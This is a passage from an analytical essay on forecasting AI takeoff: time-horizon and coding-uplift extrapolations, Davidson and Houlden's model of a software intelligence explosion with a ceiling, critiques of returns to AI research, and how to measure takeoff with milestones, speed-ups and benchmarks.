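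However, agents with a 50% horizon of 80 hours would still fail about half of 80-hour tasks. Even if they succeeded at each task 99% of the time, they would complete a chain of 50 only 61% of the time and a chain of 500 less than 1% of the time. They would have to notice failed tasks and redo them. How well they did this would determine whether the horizon jumps, climbs gradually or stays finite.

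Kokotajlo accepts that a sudden jump is possible, but argues that forecasters should be unsure when it will come, so the probability that it has happened should rise fairly smoothly with time. This is a good reason to include early dates in a forecast, but it doesn't imply that the horizon itself will accelerate smoothly. If a jump is equally likely in each of the next 120 months, the chance that it has happened rises by ten percentage points a year, even though there may be no sign of it in the measured horizon beforehand.

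The forecasters have a fallback argument in case horizons become extremely long but stay finite. Other methods, such as extrapolating revenue, suggest a date for superintelligence. If a superintelligent AI would have a horizon of, say, a million work-years, exponential growth might be too slow to reach it by that date. This argument was more persuasive when horizons were short and doubling slowly. A 15-minute horizon that doubles every seven months would take about 19 years to reach a million work-years, while a 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would take less than eight. The argument also takes its date for superintelligence from the other methods, so it can't independently support that date.

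Measurements could eventually distinguish the paths. Under the 10% rule, the doubling time halves each time the horizon grows about 96-fold. If the horizon started at 27 hours, it would reach about 2,600 hours after a year and a half, and the doubling time would have fallen to 1.8 months. Under exponential growth, the doubling time would still be 3.6 months. But measuring horizons that long requires timing people on tasks that last more than a work-year, which is slow and expensive. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have basically given up measuring horizons by 2027.

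According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's estimate of how long time horizons take to double fell from seven months to about three and a half when it considered only newer AI systems. This could be part of a continuing decline or a single switch to a faster exponential. In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned against a continuing decline because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, including ones that nobody expects to become infinite. He thought companies had temporarily gained speed by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts.

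### From time horizons to measured speed-ups

During 2026 the forecasters revised their dates several times and came to rely less on time horizons. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount.

By the middle of the year, they had concluded that time horizons had two serious weaknesses as a basis for the forecast. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, and gave uplift the most weight. An uplift of 2 means AI makes a company's software engineers twice as fast.

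The simplest version of the uplift forecast assumes that the extra speed due to AI, which is uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes about 21 months.

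This calculation has a finite target, so it doesn't require the time horizon to become infinite. If growth were superexponential, with each doubling 10% shorter than the one before, reaching the target would take 18 months instead of 21. That three-month difference is smaller than the 19 months in the earlier example, which used a horizon of 100 work-years, because this target is only a few doublings away.

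The starting uplift is the weak point. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated an average uplift of 4, but a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives 13 months and one of 1.2 gives 33.

The full version of the model also assumes that AI will eventually outperform people at everything. It uses a logistic curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can automate. If the curve's ceiling were 100%, AI would approach full automation but never reach it, and people would always be better at some important tasks. The forecasters consider that unrealistic, so they set the ceiling above 100%, which lets the curve reach full automation at a finite level of ability. They still expect uplift to grow almost exponentially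 until AI is close to that level.

The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Provided nobody deliberately slows development by much, they all now expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

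METR's estimate influenced this revision more than any other evidence, so someone who rejects the infinite-horizon argument could still accept the new dates. But the estimate is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's published report, saying the evidence could help competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

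A more direct challenge comes from data on AI's everyday use. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, according to OpenAI's internal figures, the length of real research task the company's AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real work often lacks. AI could therefore reach an infinite horizon on benchmark tasks while its horizon for work at an AI company remained finite.

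## Forecasts that put a ceiling on AI software

How much AI will improve once it does its own research depends on how much room for improvement is left. Anyone forecasting this therefore has to say how good AI will eventually become, which a forecast of infinite time horizons can leave open. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Houlden, tries to estimate both the speed and the size of such an explosion. With the paper's middle estimates and no ceiling, its growth equation would make AI software infinitely good in less than a year. Davidson and Houlden therefore add a ceiling, which slows progress long before software gets near it.

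### How better software speeds up research

The model starts when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person. These systems improve the company's software, which lets the company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further. Experiments also require computing power, which the model holds constant.

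Let S be the level of software, L the amount of research labour and C the computing power available for experiments. Research input is

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

and software improves at

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

where a is a constant. The other three constants have simple meanings, and the figures in brackets are Davidson and Houlden's middle estimates.

- α is how much research depends on thinking as opposed to experiments (0.5).
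- λ is below 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work (0.6).
- β is how quickly improvements get harder to find (0.25).

Since AI does the research, L is proportional to S. C is constant, so the two equations reduce to

dS/dt = k × S^(1 + λα − β)

This has the same form as dx/dt = kx^(1+e), which diverges whenever e is above zero. Here e is λα − β, or 0.05.

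The *returns to software research*, r, express the same condition as a ratio:

r = λα/β

The middle estimates give an r of 0.3/0.25, or 1.2. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, software doubles 1.2 times, which makes it about 2.3 times as good. If r is above 1, the growing supply of AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, the two balance and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

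Davidson and Houlden estimate that software had recently been doubling every three months and that full automation would make it double eight times as fast. The first doubling would then take about 11 days. If r stayed at 1.2, each later doubling would take 3.4% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 11 months.

### How the ceiling takes effect

To prevent this, Davidson and Houlden lower r by a fixed amount each time software doubles, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is N doublings away at the start, then after n doublings

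r = r₀ × (1 − n/N)

where r₀ is the starting value. Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1, which happens at

n/N = 1 − 1/r₀

This is one sixth of the doublings to the ceiling if r starts at 1.2, and 72% if r starts at 3.6, the highest value they consider.

The forecast ceiling on how efficiently a company can train AI is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting level, or about 20 to 53 doublings. With r starting at 1.2, progress begins to slow after about three doublings if the ceiling is at the low end of that range and nine if it is at the high end. If training could ultimately become a million times as efficient as at the start, the slowdown would begin when it was only ten times as efficient.

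The next table applies this rule, using the middle estimate for everything except the ceiling. As in Davidson and Houlden, each doubling in training efficiency counts as two doublings of software, because a company can use the gain both to train a more capable AI and to run more copies.

| Distance to the ceiling (orders of magnitude) | Fastest software progress, compared with before automation | Months until training is 10 times as efficient | Months until 1,000 times | Months until 1 million times |
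|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 times | 2.3 | 7.6 | Never |
| 11 | 10 times | 2.3 | 6.3 | 20 |
| 16 | 11 times | 2.3 | 6.0 | 13 |
| No ceiling | No limit | 2.3 | 5.5 | 8 |

A forecast has to specify a ceiling to predict the explosion's total size, but the ceiling makes little difference to how the explosion starts. The first tenfold gain takes 2.3 months in every row, and the ceiling delays a thousandfold gain by at most about two months. A millionfold gain takes 8 months with no ceiling and 20 months with a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, and it is never reached if the ceiling is 6 orders of magnitude away.

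In the table, most of the speed also comes from the initial jump. Automation immediately makes progress eight times as fast, and the feedback loop raises this to only 9 to 11 times before r falls below 1. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are sceptical of a software intelligence explosion and doubt that one would last for more than one order of magnitude of progress in algorithms. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is six orders of magnitude away, the acceleration would end after exactly one order of magnitude, although slower progress would continue.

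These results depend on how r falls as well as on where the ceiling is. Suppose the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, but r stays at 1.2 until software is within one order of magnitude of it. Software would cover the first ten orders of magnitude in about 10 months and would then be improving 80 times as fast as before automation, instead of 10 times. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their rule could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might fall sharply far from the ceiling because further gains require huge experiments, or they might stay high until software has almost reached it.

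The infinity could also disappear if the time needed to produce each new generation of AI stopped falling, which Ord expects to happen at some point. If each generation still improved on the last by the same percentage, progress would speed up while generations were getting shorter, then settle into a very fast exponential, and level off only near a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden include retraining time in one version of their model. Each time software progress becomes twice as fast, training runs have to take half as long, which uses up one doubling of software. Including retraining time changes their main probabilities by no more than two percentage points. But this version lets training time keep halving, so it would still diverge without the ceiling.

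### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden don't rely on the middle estimates alone. They run the model many times, drawing each input at random from a range.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling (orders of magnitude) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

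Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up using several rough methods. Five AI researchers gave answers that implied about a tenfold speed-up when asked for a total, and a 28-fold one when asked about each source of gain separately. In the growth equation, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a total of about 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value, 8, partly because weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

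They conclude that there is about a 60% chance of three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of ten years' worth. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, with more computing power and better software contributing about equally. Three years separated GPT-2, an early language model, from ChatGPT.

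The ceiling affects the ten-year result much more than the three-year one. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden treat a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away as leaving room for 6 to 16 years of progress. Every simulation therefore has room for three years of progress, but 40% have room for less than ten, because the distance to the ceiling is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. Even if the initial speed-up were enormous and r never fell, the model's probability of ten years of progress in one year could not exceed 60%.

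For the same reason, the inputs rule out 30 years of progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden say this would require either efficiency gains of 30 orders of magnitude or a fundamentally new approach to AI, which they consider more likely. In another version of the model, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. This version starts from today's less advanced software, so they move the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away and raise r's middle value to 1.7. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%.

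The closer a level of ability is to the ceiling, the more the ceiling affects the forecast date for reaching it. The AI Futures Model also levels off at a ceiling, but its forecasters say the ceiling rarely changes the time to superintelligence by much. This makes sense if superintelligence is well below the ceiling. In the first table, raising the ceiling from 11 to 16 orders of magnitude makes a thousandfold gain arrive about nine days sooner. If superintelligence required a millionfold gain, the same change would make it arrive seven months sooner.

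### Where the distance to the ceiling comes from

Davidson and Houlden start with the human brain, which shows that a certain efficiency of learning is possible. By one estimate, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. They assume that training an AI able to automate AI research would take 10^28 operations, and that the trained AI would perform as well per operation as a human expert. The AI's training would then be four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Because both numbers are uncertain, they widen the gap to between two and six orders of magnitude. It would be two if training such an AI took only 10^26 operations.

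The efficiency of human learning isn't the limit either. A person takes in roughly one piece of information a second, or about a billion over 30 years, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections. Language models use computing power most efficiently when they train on about 20 pieces of text for every adjustable number in the model. If the same ratio applied to the brain, it would have far too little data for its size. Correcting this could make learning more than 10,000 times as efficient, one of several possible gains that Davidson and Houlden list.

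| Possible gain over human learning | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on enough data | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| Studying only what is relevant to AI research | 3 times | 10 times |
| Using better teaching material | 3 times | 300 times |
| Avoiding the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 times | 100 times |
| Combining the traits that make some people cleverer than others | 3 times | 10 times |
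| Using a better learning algorithm | 3 times | 30 times |
| Letting AIs share information without using language | 3 times | 10 times |

Multiplying the low estimates gives about 7,000, or 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 90 trillion, or 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 looked extremely high and might count some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

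In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) had used similar reasoning to reach an estimate of about 13 orders of magnitude. They started from a larger training run of 10^29 operations and allowed for 4 to 12 orders of magnitude of improvement beyond human learning.

They also estimate limits for hardware, where physics provides a firmer basis for the estimates. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so a conventional computer can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits per joule. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases eight bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. At ten bits per operation, the limit is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips manage about 10^13, so they could improve roughly three-millionfold, or by six and a half orders of magnitude. The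 present type of chip can achieve only about two of those orders of magnitude. Reversible computing avoids erasing information, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply to it, and this ceiling might not be final.

Companies can also make more chips, up to the limits of the energy supply. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could perhaps rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow 300,000 times as much energy for AI, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the energy the sun emits would add another nine orders of magnitude.

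| What AI improves | Room for growth in effective compute (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 |
| Software and chip technology | about 19 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production, using energy captured on Earth | about 24 |
| The same, using all the sun's energy | about 33 |

These limits are closest to Bostrom's technological maturity, since they leave out regulation, cost and other human constraints. Landauer's limit and the sun's output come from physics, although applying them requires some judgement about how people would use energy. The figure for software is the least certain, and the whole forecast of a software intelligence explosion relies on it.

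### Whether the size is only a guess

Critics on an online forum objected that the ceiling largely determines how big the explosion is, and that Davidson and Houlden had no real evidence for where it lies. The critics thought the equations and thousands of simulations made the forecast look much better supported than it was. One critic added that estimating how far intelligence can improve requires answers to so many open questions that the reasoning is almost circular.

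Davidson replied that the paper contains some evidence about size. If r is already below 1, which is quite plausible, the explosion will be short wherever the ceiling is. Ten orders of magnitude is also a very large gain by historical standards, so r could easily fall below 1 along the way. Readers can check the rough estimates behind the gap between AI and human learning, and behind some of the gains beyond it. Davidson admitted that other gains came from asking people with relevant expertise to guess, and added warnings to the paper that its estimate of the distance to the ceiling involves a fair amount of guesswork.

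Davidson is right that a rough estimate can be informative. The forecast would have changed if current AI had turned out to learn as efficiently as people, or a trillion times less efficiently. But in the middle of the range, seven of the eleven orders of magnitude lie beyond human learning, where there is no working example to compare with. The high estimate for that part was fourteen orders of magnitude before Davidson and Houlden reduced it to ten by judgement. The critics are therefore right about the forecasts that depend most on the ceiling, such as ten years of progress in one year.

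Past progress doesn't narrow the range much. The computation needed to match GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years, and Davidson and Houlden don't know of a much larger gain over any period. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the improvement at 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is still less than three orders of magnitude. A forecast of eleven more orders of magnitude therefore goes far beyond past gains, but those gains don't show a ceiling either.

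An explosion could also stop well below the ultimate limit. Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from those of a particular type of chip, approach to algorithms or the available training data. For example, the best possible neural network might be much worse than the best possible AI. If researchers were confined to neural networks, the explosion would end at that lower limit, before reaching the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

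### Estimates of r

Whether progress accelerates after full automation depends on r, for which there is more evidence. Davidson and Houlden start from an Epoch AI study of image-recognition programs, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They then make five adjustments to this figure.

| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
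| Companies also improve AI after its main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer make easy discoveries by moving to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its ceiling | 1.2 |

The last adjustment makes even the start of the forecast depend on the ceiling, especially if the ceiling is close. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its ceiling today and will have covered three of them by 2030, which lowers r by about 0.5. If the ceiling were 20 orders of magnitude away, the same calculation would give an r of about 1.4. If it were only five away, r would be about 0.7 and progress would slow down from the first day of full automation.

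More recent estimates also tend to be slightly above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) draws mainly on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Davidson and Houlden also start with an r of 1.2 but let it fall, so in their middle case the loop increases the initial speed by only about a quarter.

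Chan and colleagues point out that experiments might be a bottleneck. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion, but it could if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Nobody outside the AI companies has enough data to tell which is true. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%.

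Efficiency and capability may also have different returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research capacity as depending, in the long run, on the weaker of two effects. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. An explosion occurs only if the weaker effect gives an r above 1. Suppose efficiency alone would give an r of 1.5, but AI takes over the remaining human tasks so slowly that capability gives 0.8. Progress would then slow down, because running more copies of an AI is little help with tasks that none of them can do.

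Cunningham and colleagues look at the loop as it works today, before full automation. They ask how much faster software improves when its level rises by 1%. If the answer is more than 1%, acceleration can sustain itself without more people or chips. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, better software to build on contributes 1 − β, or 0.75%, and more AI researchers contribute λα, or 0.3%, for a total of 1.05%, just above the threshold.

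Cunningham and colleagues measure the present loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would make research about four times as productive, compared with 2.4 times for a 9% gain.

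Two of the researchers who wrote the paper call this calculation "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026). They list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and computing power, but don't consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam expects AI eventually to improve itself without human help, but thinks each step would still bring diminishing returns. Overcoming them would take a large breakthrough.

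Naam reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens, the units of text that AI reads and writes, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. If the extra tokens caused the whole increase, each doubling of token use produced about 7% more experiments. This may understate AI's contribution, since some of the tokens were used for other work and the experiments may have become better. A shortage of chips could also have limited the number of experiments, but that would support Naam's view that more AI labour alone doesn't achieve much.

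Naam's second essay focuses on running many AI agents in parallel. Agents can solve many separate problems faster, but in the experiments Naam reviews, adding more agents helps less and less with harder problems, and sometimes stops helping. Forecasters assume very different returns to research labour. According to Naam, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling it makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate is 1.23 times.

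Weak returns to parallel agents would lower r if improvements kept getting harder to find at the same rate. With β at 0.25, reducing λα from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower r from 1.2 to 0.4. But Davidson and Houlden infer r from how much software improved as the number of human researchers grew, not from separate measurements of λα and β. That record already reflects effort lost to duplicated work, so Naam's evidence counts against r above 1 to the extent that extra AI agents contribute less than extra people did. Experiments with fixed problems show this only in part, because research also involves choosing which problems to work on.

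*Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects automated researchers to contribute a great deal. Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous open problem in about three years. In both fields, AI can practise on thousands of problems whose answers are easy to check. Patel adds that today's AI works about ten times as fast as a person and doesn't stop at night or at weekends, so each automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work a week. This supports a large initial speed-up but doesn't show that r is above 1, because r depends on whether improvements get harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows.

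The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with Naam. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has become more expensive, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR found that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as before, which suggests the opposite, but *Iron Makes Iron* reports the objection that the company's spending on computing power has grown even faster. METR had concluded that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, but that doesn't settle how much of it came from extra computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers.

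The estimates of 9% against 15% and of a loop 5 to 10 times too weak both describe partial automation. Neither directly measures r after full automation, when people would no longer delay any part of the work. Naam expects diminishing returns to persist even then. Chan and colleagues think newer AI systems are probably approaching the threshold. Better data from AI companies on how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers would do more to settle this than a better estimate of the ceiling.

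If Naam is right, the ceiling hardly matters. Suppose full automation again makes software progress eight times as fast, but r is 0.6 and there is no ceiling. Each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the one before. After a year and a half, training is about 180 times as efficient, and software is improving no faster than it did before automation.

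## Whether takeoff can be timed without a final milestone

Suppose again that automated researchers make training 180 times as efficient in 18 months, and that software then improves no faster than it did before automation. At the old pace, the same gain would have taken about 45 months. If takeoff means a period of unusually fast progress, this one lasted 18 months, but if it means the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, we can't say whether it has finished until we decide how capable a superintelligence has to be.

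### Measuring the gap between milestones

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could do 20% of human jobs to AI that could do all of them. In a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts this at about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. "Could do" refers only to intelligence, so an AI that knows how to fix a sink counts even if it has no robot body.

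To estimate how long takeoff would last, Davidson measured the gap between the two milestones in the effective compute needed to train each AI system. GPT-4 took roughly 10^24 operations, and an earlier Open Philanthropy study had put human-level AI at about 10^35, so AI able to do 20% of jobs had to lie between them. Existing AI seemed far from that level, which limited the gap between it and human-level AI to about nine orders of magnitude. But the brain sizes of more and less able people differ by less than one order of magnitude, which suggests a small gap. Davidson settled on a range of one to nine orders of magnitude, with the most weight around four.

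If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as it has recently, gaps of one, four and nine orders of magnitude take one, four and nine years to close. In Davidson's model, AI also speeds up research and attracts more investment along the way, which shortens these times.

The measured length of takeoff depends on which milestone marks its end, as well as on the pace of progress. Suppose takeoff ends when AI can do every job, and the last 2% of jobs need ten times as much effective compute as expected. At the same steady pace, takeoff then lasts a year longer, even though AI develops exactly as before and can already do the other 98%.

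The case for milestones is that nobody can say how long a takeoff lasts without saying when it starts and stops. Milestones also fit many of the decisions people have to make. A government that wants safeguards in place before AI can run research by itself needs a date for that ability, which it can't work out from the speed-up alone. If the pace of progress doubles and stays there, an ability that was three years away at the old pace arrives in 18 months, while one that was twelve years away still takes six years.

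People often disagree about dates because they have different milestones in mind. On thezvi, Mowshowitz separates the time until AI has a particular ability from the time until it changes the physical world, takes over AI research or leaves people unable to change course. He finds it useful to speak of a point at which recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, has clearly begun, though he doesn't think it will begin at one exact moment.

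None of these milestones has to be final. In Davidson's forecast, AI continues to improve after it can do every job, and the AI Futures Project expects its Superhuman AI Researcher to build more capable successors. Forecasters need to choose a milestone to time takeoff, but they don't need to assume that progress stops there or serves a purpose.

A short gap between milestones also doesn't mean that takeoff comes early. Alexander compares a gradual takeoff, in which AI helps with research from the start, with a sudden one that depends on a single breakthrough. The gradual path takes longer to get from 20% to 100%, but AI's early help can put it ahead of the sudden path at every date.

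### Disputes over AGI

The most popular endpoint is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will not have sudden effects on reaching any particular level of ability. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion left no doubt that it worked or that it mattered. Businesses need years to reorganise around a new technology, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI would do little to help them decide what to do next. If people instead define AGI by its economic effects, they can recognise it only after those effects appear, which is too late for it to serve as a warning.

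This is a strong argument against using AGI to date an economic transformation. It is weaker against a milestone such as automated AI research, because a company could use the AI it has just built without waiting for the rest of the economy. But AI research is also likely to be automated unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves its models to users.

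The same problem affects claims about the singularity. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both said that it has arrived. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies that neither has defined it. He considers several definitions, including technological growth beyond human control, people merging with machines, and a future that nobody can foresee. Another is I. J. Good's 1965 description of a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity and so can design better machines. Marcus thinks AI has met none of these definitions. He prefers a list of ten difficult tasks that he drew up for a bet, and by his count AI can do at most two. The list fixes the test in advance, though people may still disagree about whether an AI has passed.

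*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's thinking, and scores progress toward it as a percentage. Ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics and long-term memory, each count for 10 points. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. That is a gain of about one point a month, and a straight line through the two scores reaches 100% around the start of 2029.

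The straight line assumes that every point is equally hard to gain, which is doubtful. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and further gains in mathematics can't make up for that. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. The equal weights are also a choice, and different weights would change the score of every AI below 100%. Even if everyone accepted the target, the scale couldn't measure progress beyond a well-educated adult to superintelligence, the part of takeoff that worries forecasters most.

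### Measuring a change of pace

The alternative is to compare the present pace with an earlier one:

speed-up = (points gained per year now) / (points gained per year in the baseline period)

A speed-up of 2 means that one year brings as much progress as two years did at the earlier rate. Calculating it requires a baseline and a scale on which differences are meaningful, but no final value. Davidson and Houlden defined speed-up this way when they estimated the chance of three or ten years of progress in one. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* likewise describes the possible effect of automated research as many years of progress within months.

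Decisions can also depend on pace. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development. The threshold is a speed because faster progress leaves less time to check each AI before it helps build the next.

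This kind of line avoids arguments about what AGI means, but people can still disagree about whether a company has crossed it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe it had crossed the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

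The measured speed-up depends on the baseline as much as on the current pace. If an index rises by 20 points in a year, after rising by 10 points a year in the baseline period, the speed-up is 2. But if the baseline years were unusually slow and the normal pace was 14 points a year, the speed-up is only about 1.4.

An earlier baseline can have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. If the rise sped up by another 90% in late 2025, the new pace could correctly be described as either 1.9 times the rate of the previous 18 months or 3.6 times the rate before April 2024.

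The pace of AI progress can show that a takeoff has begun, and it can be measured today without an endpoint, but measuring or forecasting how long the takeoff lasts requires one. One natural choice is the date when progress falls back to its old pace, as in the 18-month example. This doesn't require naming a level of ability in advance, but nobody can observe the end until it comes, and if progress never slows again, the takeoff has no end.

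### Benchmarks that run out

Many AI benchmarks have a top score, but the technology can keep improving after reaching it. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the system.

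The score rose more than 16-fold in 13 months. It can't do so again, because a perfect score would be only 2.4 times Fable 5.2's. The odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure, are a better measure of the trend, and they rose about 27-fold. The last two rows of the table show what would happen if the odds kept rising at that rate.

| Date | Successes per failure | Score | Rise in score (percentage points) |
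|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.026 | 2.5% | – |
| November 2026 | 0.70 | 41.3% | 39 |
| 13 months later | 19 | 95.1% | 54 |
| 26 months later | 530 | 99.8% | 5 |

The score rises faster and then almost stops rising, although the odds grow at a constant rate throughout. Someone who looked only at percentages could report an acceleration in the third row and a plateau in the fourth, but both would be effects of the scale's shape.

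Once an AI answers nearly every question on a test correctly, the test can show only that its ability is at least a certain level. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that this matters for safety because companies justify releasing an AI partly by showing that its risk is below some limit. The post suggests using problems that nobody has solved yet, such as the open problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. These are harder to exhaust, but an AI that solves none of them could be close to succeeding or very far from it.

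Researchers usually replace an exhausted benchmark with a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so there is no long-term trend to follow.

### Scales with no top

METR's time horizon rates every task by how long it takes people. The first version put software tasks that take a person a few seconds on the same scale as research problems that take a full day. This makes it possible to compare GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, with AI that writes complex programs.

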